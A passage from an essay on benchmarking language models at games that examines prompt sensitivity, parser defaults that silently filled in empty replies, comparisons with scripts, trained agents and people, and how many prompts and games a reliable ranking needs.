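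Two computer science graduate students each wrote a prompt for the game 2048, and the optimiser revised both. If the method works, the choice between the two students' prompts should affect a model's score less after revision. The table shows the difference in average score between the two prompts, this time on the game's ordinary scale.

| Model | Students' prompts | Optimised prompts |
|---|---|---|
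| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 219 | 145 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 389 | 142 |
| o4-mini | 752 | 469 |

The differences shrank by 34% to 64%, which the researchers present as evidence that the method reduces variance. But each average comes from three runs, and every difference in the table is smaller than the standard deviation of either average. With the students' prompts, for example, o4-mini scored 4,432 ± 1,096 and 3,680 ± 963. Two sets of three games with the same prompt could easily differ by that much. The results therefore do not show that the students' prompts led to different play, or that the optimised ones led to more similar play.

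One of the optimised prompts also appears to contain a mistake. As printed, it has the game history where the current board should be. This may be only a misprint, but if the models received that text, they had to work out the board from earlier turns.

All four prompts include strategy advice, such as keeping the highest tile in a corner, so the benchmark's 2048 scores measure play with some coaching. The prompt with the best average is not necessarily equally good for every model, and the Hanabi results show how much a prompt's effect can vary between models.

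For Ace Attorney, the researchers instead tried to stop models from using what they already knew. Fans have published the game's script online, and among six models, those that could reproduce it more closely tended to score higher (a correlation of 0.87). The researchers then replaced the characters' names with labels such as "Lawyer 1", paraphrased the clues, and told the models to forget what they knew about the game and explain each action. The correlation fell to 0.62, though the researchers conclude that it disappeared. With six models, 0.62 is not statistically significant, but this does not rule out that some models still remembered the script.

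### Two scores for DeepSeek R1 in Hanabi

*SPIN-Bench* (2025) covers planning tasks, board games, cooperative card games and negotiation. Ramesh and colleagues report that DeepSeek R1 scored 6 out of 25 on its two-player Hanabi test. In their own study, the same model averaged 14.2 with the short Watson prompt, which does not explain the rules.

The available evidence suggests that the difference in prompts does not explain R1's lower *SPIN-Bench* score. When Ramesh and colleagues tested Grok-3-mini, it scored about two points higher with the *SPIN-Bench* prompt than with the Watson prompt. If R1 responds the same way, the *SPIN-Bench* prompt should have raised its score. R1 might respond differently, but the researchers did not run it with both prompts.

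The scoring rule does not seem to explain the gap either. According to Ramesh and colleagues, *SPIN-Bench* and their own study both let a team keep its points after it loses its last life.

The number of games and the choice of deals could still explain the low score. Ramesh and colleagues gave every model the same ten two-player deals, and they criticise *SPIN-Bench* for not reporting how many games it played or which deals it used. If it played only a few, one or two early collapses could have pulled the average down to 6. Grok-3-mini had one such collapse in its games with the Watson prompt, which left it with only 3 points. A short reply limit could also have hurt R1, which writes long chains of reasoning, but this is conjecture.

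The discrepancy matters because *SPIN-Bench* concludes that language models have serious trouble coordinating under uncertainty. A score of 6 would be strong evidence for this, and 14.2 is weaker evidence, though it is still well below the 20 or more that the best agents trained for Hanabi reach. Running R1 with both prompts on the same deals in the same harness would show how much of the gap comes from the prompt wording.

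### Empty replies recorded as moves

The clearest case of a harness error comes from Pechon-Elkins and Chun's study of bluffing under three descriptions of a game. In the main part of the study, in February 2026, seven models played 1,855 games. The harness limited each reply to 1,024 tokens, and for some reasoning models this limit included reasoning that the harness did not receive. These models often used all the tokens before writing an answer, and returned nothing.

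The parsers did not report an error. They filled in a fixed move, and the game went on. Moonshot's Kimi K2 Thinking was the worst affected:

| Game | Move filled in by the parser | Share of Kimi K2's moves | What it looked like |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strategic Claim (bluffing) | Claim 1 and challenge any claim of 5 or more | 99.5% | A player who never bluffs |
| Repeated Prisoner's Dilemma | Betray the other player | 78% | A ruthless player |
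| Sealed-bid auction | Bid half of what the item is worth to the bidder | 88.8% | Perfect equilibrium play |

In Strategic Claim, the parser supplied 1,274 of Kimi K2's 1,280 moves because the model failed to answer. This failure made the model look timid in one game and expert in another, depending on the default move the programmers had chosen.

Kimi K2's recorded rate of cooperation fell from 77% to 5% over the 15 rounds of the Prisoner's Dilemma because the model stopped answering and its missing moves were recorded as betrayals. These default moves also won games, since a player who betrays a cooperator earns 5 points and the cooperator earns 0. In their first release, Pechon-Elkins and Chun described the drop as strategic timing, as if the model had won its partners' trust and then exploited it. They have since withdrawn their whole description of Kimi K2's play.

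OpenAI's GPT-5-mini had the same problem in Strategic Claim, where 1,101 of its 1,280 replies were empty. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, only 19 of its 1,920 replies were empty, so a quick check of that game would have suggested that the reply limit was long enough.

The result records did not distinguish default moves from moves the models chose. Pechon-Elkins and Chun found the problem by checking each recorded move against the model's raw reply. They now include a model in a game's ratings only if at least half of its moves pass this check.

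Other harnesses deal with missing replies more safely. In *Age of LLM*, the harness prompts the model again if it cannot parse a reply, up to three attempts in all. If every attempt fails, it pauses the match and later replays the same turn. Ricci reports that 108 turns needed at least one retry and only two used up all three attempts. The harness discards readable moves that break the rules and counts them separately, and there were 295 of these among 5,258 actions.

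### How the defaults changed other models' ratings

When a harness makes moves for one model, it also affects the scores of that model's opponents. In Strategic Claim, the default player was easy to beat. Opponents who claimed 2, 3 or 4 earned 3 points for the higher claim without risking a challenge. An honest claim of 5 or 6 earned 5 points, because the default player challenged it and lost. Opponents did badly only if they bluffed by claiming 5 or 6, because they lost 4 points when challenged.

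Pechon-Elkins and Chun calculated the ratings again after removing invalid moves and dropping Kimi K2 and GPT-5-mini from this game:

| Model | Original rating | Corrected rating | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 1720 | 1562 | −158 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 1693 | 1517 | −176 |
| DeepSeek V3 | 1656 | 1507 | −149 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 1574 | 1426 | −148 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 1530 | 1488 | −42 |

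They attribute the whole change to inflation from easy wins, but much of it comes from how the scale works. The corrected ratings average 1500, and the original ratings for all seven models appear to have done so too. Dropping two models with very low ratings therefore lowers the other five models' ratings by 135 points on average, even if the gaps between them stay the same.

The main distortion was in the rating gaps between models. GPT-4o-mini's lead over Gemini 2.5 Flash fell from 163 points to 29. A 163-point lead corresponds to an expected score of about 72% in games between the two, and a 29-point lead to 54%. Gemini 2.0 Flash went from 44 points ahead of Gemini 2.5 Flash to 62 points behind it. The ratings have a typical error of about 40 points, so the order of the two Gemini models is uncertain in both cases.

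In the Prisoner's Dilemma, Kimi K2's defaults won games instead of losing them. The other models' ratings rose by 116 to 144 points after the correction. Because these increases are similar in size, they come almost entirely from removing a model with a very high rating. The defaults distorted the ranking mainly by putting Kimi K2 at the top.

The distorted gaps also produced a false finding. The first release reported a correlation of −0.95 between ratings in the bluffing game and in a game about judging what a partner knows, which suggested that models good at one were bad at the other. Four models had enough valid replies in both games to check this. Their correlation was −0.98 with the ratings based on all recorded moves and −0.36 with the corrected ratings, which is too uncertain with four models to mean much. Almost all of these four models' moves were their own, but their original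 ratings were misleading because they had played opponents whose moves the parser had made up.

### Whether benchmarks should allow extra help

Ricci argues for prompts without advice because a model can carry out a strategy given in the prompt, which hides the model's own reasoning. The Diplomacy benchmark uses plain prompts for a similar reason. The StarCraft II experiments support this concern, since a human expert's plan may account for most of GPT-3.5's gains there. Banning extra help also keeps the skill of harness builders from determining how models rank.

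The opposing argument is that a bare prompt can understate how well a model would do in use, where people can give it notes, tools and readable data. *LMGAME-BENCH* offers some support for this. With modules, o3's score rose from 2 boxes placed to 8 in Sokoban, and from 8 correct actions to 16 in Ace Attorney. In Candy Crush without modules, Gemini 2.5 Pro had the best average, at 177 candies, while o3 cleared 106, fewer than the random-play average of 117. With modules, o3 cleared 647 and Gemini 416. The figures for o3 in Ace Attorney and Candy Crush come from single runs, but the scores without modules are so close to random play that they are weak evidence of which model is better.

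A bare prompt can also make a task harder for reasons that have little to do with strategy. In *Age of LLM*, the models keep no notes between turns. Each turn, they receive the visible board, the enemy buildings and deposits they have found, the results of the previous turn and a record of the diplomacy. About 58% of their illegal actions came from losing track of the board, for example by giving orders to a unit that no longer existed. Ricci treats the rate of illegal actions as a measure of how well a model keeps track of a situation it cannot fully see. A model that could keep notes might make fewer of these errors, although in Hanabi even strong models kept poor notes.

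Help in a prompt is easier to defend when it leaves the model to work out its own moves. Listing the position of every box in Sokoban gives a model the same information as the screenshot, and the model still has to find the solution. The memory module's reflections are harder to defend because o3 writes them and they often recommend what to do next. o3 may therefore account for part of GPT-4o's rise from 70.4 to 107.0 in the game 2048, and someone who uses GPT-4o alone might not see the same gain.

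## Comparing a prompted model with a baseline

Before comparing two players, a researcher has to decide what the comparison should measure. In Kuhn poker, Qwen-2.5-7B scored higher than GPT-4o-mini with the plain prompt and lower with the tree-of-thought prompt. After MEMO had searched for a good prompt for each model, Qwen was ahead again, by 60.0% to 55.6%. These results don't contradict each other, because both models used the same type of prompt in the first two comparisons, while each used a prompt found for it in the third.

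| Claim | Design it needs | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| One model is better under a particular prompt | The same prompt and harness for both models | Which is better under another prompt |
| One model is better when each has a well-tuned prompt | A separate search for each model with an equal budget, then a test on new games | Which is better for someone who does no tuning |
| A prompted model beats a bot, a trained agent or a human | The same information and advice on both sides | Which other opponents the model would beat |

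### Splitting a score into parts

The score of one model under one prompt is the sum of five parts:

score = mean + model + prompt + model-prompt interaction + chance

The mean is the average over all the models and prompts in the test. The model part is the difference between the model's average and that mean, and the prompt part is the same difference for the prompt. The interaction is what remains of a result after subtracting these three, provided there are enough games to average out chance.

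Subtracting one model's score from another's under the same prompt cancels the mean and the prompt part, which are equal for both models. A prompt that raises every model's win rate by 20 points therefore leaves the ranking unchanged. The model parts stay the same from prompt to prompt, so apart from chance, only the interaction can put a model ahead under one prompt and behind under another.

*How many prompts, models, and runs?* (2026), a tutorial on using language models to mark language learners' answers, makes the same distinction. It separates errors that change the ranking of the answers from errors that move all the marks up or down together.

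The bluffing game of Pechon-Elkins and Chun provides a small example, with bluff rates as the scores:

| | Narrative prompt | Formal prompt | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 0.079 | 0.674 | 0.3765 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.588 | 0.589 | 0.5885 |
| Average | 0.3335 | 0.6315 | 0.4825 |

GPT-4o-mini's average is 0.106 below the overall mean, and the narrative prompt's is 0.149 below it. With only these two differences, the expected rate for GPT-4o-mini with the narrative prompt would be 0.4825 − 0.106 − 0.149 = 0.2275. The actual rate was 0.079, so the interaction is −0.1485. The interaction has the same size in the other three cells of the table, positive in two and negative in one.

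Squaring each part and dividing by the total gives its share of the variance between the four cells:

| Part | Size | Square | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model | 0.106 | 0.0112 | 20% |
| Prompt | 0.149 | 0.0222 | 40% |
| Interaction | 0.1485 | 0.0221 | 40% |

The two models' averages are 0.212 apart. The interaction adds 0.297 to that gap under the narrative prompt and subtracts 0.297 under the formal one, which reverses the models' order. If the rounds were independent, each part would have a standard error of about 0.02, so the interaction is too large to be chance. GPT-4o-mini's small lead with the formal prompt could still be chance.

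These percentages illustrate the method and don't estimate the effect for games in general. They come from one pair of models and one pair of prompts, picked for their stark contrast, and a bluff rate measures disposition rather than skill. Replacing one prompt changes the percentages greatly. With the formal and minimal prompts, the model accounts for about 95% of the variance, but the total variance is 34 times smaller and could all be due to chance.

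The prompts also differ in more than wording. *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (2026) treats prompts as variants only if they share the same task, content, answer format, level of reasoning and scoring. The narrative prompt has a worked example of bluffing that the formal one lacks, so the two probably fail this test. The 40% for the interaction therefore includes any difference in how the two models used the example.

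Prompts don't always matter this much. Outside games, *Knowledge without Wisdom* (2026) compared three families of prompts, including one that asked for step-by-step reasoning. It reports that prompts explained little of the variance, even when their interaction with the model was included.

### More prompts or more games

Playing more games under one prompt reduces only the chance variation in the score. A score that is the same every time is reliable for that prompt, but the model may score very differently with another.

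A standard formula shows how well a ranking of models would hold up under other prompts of the same kind. Leaving out chance, it is

reliability = M / (M + I/P)

where M is the variance between models, I is the variance of the interaction and P is the number of prompts. Suppose the interaction varies twice as much as the models do. With one prompt, the reliability is 1 / (1 + 2) = 0.33, however many games the models play. With eight prompts, it is 1 / (1 + 2/8) = 0.80.

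The formula assumes that the tested prompts are a fair sample of those that matter. *How many prompts, models, and runs?* calls deciding which prompts matter a substantive decision, not a technical one. A test of ten polite rewordings would not show how the models compare when the prompt includes an expert's advice.

Using more prompts also doesn't reduce error from choices that stay fixed throughout the experiment. *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* includes the temperature setting and the scoring method among these choices, and recommends reporting how the result changes when they change. In games, the parser is another such choice. If it records empty replies as betrayals, it will do so under all eight prompts.

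### An expert prompt against a plain one

Suppose a new model with an expert prompt beats an older model with a plain one. The difference between their scores combines the effects of the model, the prompt and their interaction, and the data don't show how much each contributes. In the bluffing game, GPT-4o-mini with the formal prompt bluffed 9 points more often than Haiku with the narrative prompt. But averaged over both prompts, GPT-4o-mini bluffed 21 points less often than Haiku.

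Giving both models both prompts solves this problem, but it does not show whether the strategy came from the model or from whoever wrote the prompt. That distinction matters most when the prompt gives advice as detailed as that in the StarCraft II expert prompt.

The missing control is a script that follows the advice without a model, in the same harness and against the same opponents. If the script wins as often as the prompted model, following the advice is enough to explain the model's score. If the script wins more often, the model is losing games by misreading the advice or departing from it. The model has added something of its own only if it wins more often than the script.

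*RuleSmith* (2026) would be well suited to this control. It uses language models to test whether a small war game is fair to both sides. On every turn, a program uses the positions on the board to recommend an action for each unit, and the prompt lists these actions under the heading "COPY THESE EXACT ACTIONS". The 2-billion and 8-billion-parameter versions of InternVL3.5 won every game against a random player and between 54% and 78% of games against a simple rule-based bot.

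That bot follows different rules from the program that writes the recommendations. The paper reports no games in which a player simply follows the recommendations without a model, and none in which the models play without them. It acknowledges that the results describe the model together with its prompt and guidance. These results are enough for the paper's main purpose, since a game can be fair or unfair to any kind of player, but the win rates are weak evidence about the models' own strategy.

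The choice of model did affect the results. The larger model beat the smaller one in 81 of 100 games as the Empire and 76 of 100 as the Nomads, under rules that produced an almost even split when two copies of the larger model played each other. Both models received recommendations from the same program. The larger model may have copied them more accurately, or it may have departed from them when that helped. The program's own win rate would help distinguish these explanations.

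The harness in *RuleSmith* also needs a control. When a reply lacks a legal action for a unit, the harness has the unit attack if it can, gather resources if it can't attack, and move if it can do neither. Because this default is a reasonable way to play, a model that returned nothing might beat the random player. A run with empty replies would show how often that happens.

Some advice is too vague to script completely. The Diplomacy prompt tells the model to attack but does not say where, so a scripted version needs its own way to choose targets. The simplest is to pick at random among the legal orders other than holds. A prompted model that beats this program has chosen its targets better than chance, while one that only matches it may have gained just from moving more. The programmer should finish the script before seeing any results, because it is easy to improve a script or leave it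 weak to get the expected result.

A simple script can also be hard to beat. In *LUDOBENCH*, one baseline scores each move by the progress it makes, adds 100 points for a capture and 20 for reaching a safe square, and plays the move with the highest total. This rule-based player won about two games in five against the study's search program.

### A prompted model against a trained agent

*SPRING* (Wu, Prabhumoye and colleagues, 2023), an older study, shows how a comparison with a trained agent can mislead. In it, GPT-4 played Crafter, a survival game with 22 achievements, such as collecting iron and making a stone sword. GPT-4 first read the research paper that introduced the game and took notes on the actions, what each one requires and which behaviour works well. At every step, the harness then gave it nine questions to answer, ending with which action to take.

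| Player | Reward | Score | Training steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human experts | 14.3 ± 2.3 | 50.5% | – |
| GPT-4 with the paper | 12.3 ± 0.7 | 27.3% | 0 |
| DreamerV3 | 11.7 ± 1.9 | 14.5% | 1 million |
| Random player | 2.1 ± 1.3 | 1.6% | 0 |

The reward is mostly the number of achievements unlocked in a game. The score combines the success rates for all 22 achievements and favours a player who sometimes unlocks the difficult ones. GPT-4's results come from five trials. Its score is clearly higher than that of DreamerV3, an agent trained by trial and error, but the difference in reward could easily be due to chance.

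Wu and colleagues emphasise that GPT-4 needed no training, but it was given the paper, while DreamerV3 had to learn by trial and error what every tool requires. GPT-4 also received a written list of nearby objects with their distances and directions, which a separate program had read from the screen.

Without the notes from the paper, GPT-4's reward fell from 12.3 to 0.5, less than that of the random player. With only a description of the actions, it was 8.2. Comparing 12.3 with 0.5 may overstate the value of the paper's advice, because the notes also told GPT-4 which actions existed. When the harness found no valid action in a reply, it substituted the action "Do", so some of the drop may have occurred because GPT-4 failed to name actions correctly. The rise from 8.2 to 12.3 is probably a better estimate of what the rest of the paper added.

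GPT-4 also seems to have followed the paper closely. It never placed a stone, although placing one counts as an achievement and is easy to do by accident. Wu and colleagues point out that the paper does not describe placing stones as useful.

A fairer test would give the baseline the same knowledge as the prompted model. A script could work through the paper's list of requirements, always going to the nearest thing it needs next. A trained agent could learn from recordings of that script, or earn extra reward for each step on the list. Neither would necessarily match GPT-4. ELLM, an agent that had help from a language model during training, earned a reward of only 6.0 after 5 million steps.

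The result also depended on the version of GPT-4. *AgentKit* (2024) ran the *SPRING* method with GPT-4-turbo as a baseline for its own method, which used the same model. The new method earned 80% more reward than this baseline, but only about as much as *SPRING* had with the original GPT-4. Changing the model must therefore have reduced *SPRING*'s reward by more than 40%. *AgentKit* suggests that GPT-4-turbo was worse at spatial reasoning, and that its more consistent behaviour made it more likely to get stuck. Poor spatial reasoning would lower its reward under most prompts, but getting stuck could be specific to this prompt. Running both models with a second prompt would help to distinguish these explanations.

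### A prompt tuned against the test opponents

When a search selects the highest-scoring prompt, luck can account for much of that prompt's score. Suppose 20 prompts are equally good, with a true win rate of 50%, and each plays 50 games. The standard deviation of each result is about 7 percentage points, and the best of 20 results will on average be 1.9 standard deviations above the mean. The winning prompt's measured win rate will therefore average about 63%.

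Playing new games against the same opponents removes this luck. Testing whether the prompt improves play in general or only against those opponents, however, requires opponents that were not used in the search.

*Choosing LLMs for Strategic Agent Interactions* (Mammadli, Woisetschläger and colleagues, 2026) shows how large the difference could be. The study tested ten open-weight models, with 3 to 70 billion parameters, in five games. In one of them, Chicken, each player either dares or swerves, and both do worst if both dare. The 3-billion and 30-billion-parameter versions of Granite 4.1 never dared, but the 8-billion-parameter version dared in 96% of rounds. A prompt search against the two cautious versions would soon produce the advice to dare every time. That advice would keep working in new games against them, but against the 8-billion-parameter version it would usually lead to both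 players daring, the worst result for each.

The baseline should be tuned as much as the prompted model. If one model gets 2,000 games of prompt search, the other model should get 2,000 as well, and a bot with adjustable settings should get 2,000 games to tune them. Rewriting prompts by hand is also tuning, though the amount is harder to count.

### Models against people

In *Not Yet* (May 2026), Dagaev, Ivanov and colleagues reported that people outperform language models in a version of Colonel Blotto. Each player divides 100 campaign trips among nine states. Whoever makes more trips to a state wins it, and whoever wins more states wins the match. In the largest tournament, 207 strategies from people and 207 from 26 models all played one another. People won an average of 4.63 states per match, and the models won 4.37. People also took all the top ten places.

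The pooled average hides large differences between the models, which range from GPT-5 to one with a billion parameters. With one point for each match, the 414 strategies shared 414 × 413 / 2 = 85,491 points. The models' published averages add up to about 36,300 of these, which leaves the people with about 238 points each. Four models from 2025 did better than that:

| Player | Average points | Strategies |
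|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 294 | 9 |
| Grok 4 | 291 | 9 |
| GPT-5 | 277 | 10 |
| o3 | 268 | 8 |
| People | 238 | 207 |
| All models | 175 | 207 |

The paper's conclusion is correct for the average model and for the top of the table, but the average person lost to the best models of the time. The order of those four is uncertain because there were so few strategies from each model.

People and models read nearly the same rules, a closer match than in many such comparisons, but they played under different conditions. The people were volunteers who could take days over their entries and compete for prizes. The models received one prompt per tournament, which asked for the nine numbers before the explanation. That order may have hurt models without hidden reasoning. Dagaev and colleagues acknowledge that other prompts, repeated attempts or feedback could have changed how the models played.

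A next step would be to run several prompts, including one that asks for the explanation first. About 48% of the people's strategies, but only 19% of the models', put more than 11 trips into exactly five states. This pattern did well in all three of the study's tournaments, especially when the other four states got at least a few trips. Another 27% of the models' strategies and 7% of the people's were in a group that includes the nearly even split, which is easy to beat by giving up one state and strengthening the rest. It would also help to test a script that gives 18 trips to each of five random states and divides the last ten among the others, to show how much of the human advantage comes from concentrating on five states.

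*RuleSmith* also includes games against people, in which the models got the extra help. Three of its authors, who had the rulebook but no recommended actions, won 55 of 60 games against the smaller model and 48 of 60 against the larger one. The models lost most games even with the extra help, so removing it would probably not have changed who won. The three players were hardly typical, however, and most of their losses came in their first games, before they had paid attention to the scoring rules.

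### How many games are enough

Fisher's exact test gives the probability that chance alone would produce a difference at least as large as the one observed. It suits small samples because it calculates this probability by counting the possible outcomes instead of approximating it.

GPT-3.5 won none of its 12 StarCraft II games against the VeryHard opponent under the older prompt and nine of 12 under the expert prompt. If the prompt made no difference, the nine wins were equally likely to fall on any nine of the 24 games, which can be chosen in 1,307,504 ways. In 220 of these, all nine wins are under the expert prompt, and in another 220 they are all under the older one. The probability of a split this extreme would therefore be 440 / 1,307,504, or about 0.0003.

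| Comparison | Plainer prompt | Fuller prompt | p |
|---|---|---|---|
| StarCraft II, VeryHard | 0 of 12 | 9 of 12 | 0.0003 |
| StarCraft II, Harder | 7 of 14 | 9 of 12 | 0.25 |
| Diplomacy, Devstral-Small as France | 3 of 10 | 9 of 10 | 0.02 |

About a dozen games per prompt were enough to settle the first comparison but not the second. The Diplomacy result is fairly strong evidence, but the researchers had revised the prompt three times. If they had kept whichever version won most often in these games, the true probability would be higher than 0.02.

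A small p-value shows that the two conditions differ, but not whether the advice, the example reply or the extra length caused the difference, or whether another model would benefit.

Detecting a smaller effect takes far more games. At the usual 5% significance level, an experiment needs about 55 games with each prompt to have an 80% chance of detecting a rise in the win rate from 50% to 75%, and nearly 400 to detect a rise from 50% to 60%. Detecting an interaction takes even more games, because it is a difference between two differences. To show that a prompt helps one model by ten percentage points more than another, an experiment needs nearly 800 games with each of the four combinations of model and prompt.

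Mammadli and colleagues studied this problem in October 2026 by having every pairing of their ten models play 300 matches of each game. They calculated how many of the 45 differences between models they could have detected with fewer matches. That number stopped rising at about 150 matches per pairing. In some games, they could not detect the differences even with 300 matches. In their version of Colonel Blotto, nearly all the models split their resources evenly, so their play differed little.

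Their formula explains why the gains level off. The smallest difference between two models that a test can reliably detect is

2.8 × √((ω² + σ_A²/K + σ_B²/K) / M)

M is the number of opponents that both models face, and K is the number of games against each. σ_A and σ_B measure how much each model's results vary by chance against a single opponent. ω measures how much the gap between the models depends on the opponent. The factor 2.8 again corresponds to a 5% significance level and an 80% chance of detection.

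Extra games shrink only the terms divided by K. Suppose scores run from 0 to 100, both σ values are 40 and ω is 10. These numbers are invented, but they give the following detectable differences:

| Games per opponent | 8 opponents | 32 opponents |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 20.3 | 10.1 |
| 150 | 10.9 | 5.5 |
| 300 | 10.4 | 5.2 |

Playing 300 games per opponent is barely better than playing 150. Playing ten games against each of 32 opponents is better than playing 300 against each of eight, and it takes less than a seventh as many games.

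The figure of 150 applies only to these models, these games and single rounds of play. The researchers kept each game's default settings and did not compare prompts. If the gap between the model and the baseline varies with the prompt, as it can with the opponent, playing more games under the same prompt will not reduce that variation.

### A worked design

The following design would show whether strategy advice helps four models in a short two-player game and whether it changes their ranking.

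1. Three people each write a plain prompt from the same list of rules. A fourth person checks that all three give the same goal, moves and payoffs.
2. The researcher adds the same advice to each prompt. This makes six prompts, three with advice and three without, so the effect of the advice does not depend on one author's wording.
3. A programmer turns the advice into a script, which plays in the same harness. Another run replaces every reply with an empty one, to show what the parser defaults achieve on their own.
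4. Every model plays with every prompt against 12 opponents, with 25 games against each. The models get the same deals or starting positions, and they swap seats halfway through.
5. In a separate test, each model gets 2,000 games of automatic prompt search. The script gets the same number for adjusting its settings. None of the 12 test opponents takes part in the search.

Step 4 has 24 combinations of model and prompt, with 300 games each, or 7,200 in total. Each combination's win rate has a standard error of about three points, or slightly more if results vary between opponents. Each model plays 900 games across the three prompts with advice and 900 across the three without, enough to detect a change of about seven points in its win rate. This is also enough to detect a difference of about nine points between two models' gains from advice. The script should play 900 games too, so that its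 win rate is as precise as a model's with or without advice.

*LUDOBENCH* comes close to the crossed part of this design. It tested all six models under all five persona conditions on the same 480 positions, a total of 14,400 decisions, and compared them with random, rule-based and search players. But it used only one wording for each persona, and it reports its rates without confidence intervals, although each kind of choice had only 40 positions.

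The report should give the result for every combination of model and prompt, along with the number of unreadable and illegal replies. For each model, it should give the average, best and worst results across the plain prompts, and the same for the prompts with advice. Readers can then see whether one model's lead is larger than the spread from wording alone.

Model rankings can differ between prompts by chance, so a test of rank stability also needs to measure how much they differ under the same prompt. A researcher can split each prompt's games into two random halves and rank the models in each half. If two halves from the same prompt agree no better than halves from different prompts, there is no sign that the prompt reordered the models. The five-prompt Kuhn poker tournament did not include this check.

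Reporting stability separately for each type of change also helps, because an average over all the changes would hide differences between them. When Romanou and colleagues added quotation marks or line breaks around questions without worked examples, the correlation between the old and new model rankings was only 0.63 to 0.67. When they split words or put spaces around punctuation, it was 0.87 to 0.91.

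The full design is affordable for a short card game but not always for a long one. At the roughly $1.50 per match that Ricci paid for *Age of LLM*, the 7,200 games in step 4 would cost about $11,000. A researcher with less money should reduce the number of games against each opponent before dropping prompts or opponents. Playing five games against each of the 12 opponents would cost about $2,200 and still give each model 180 games with advice and 180 without, enough to detect a change of about 15 points.
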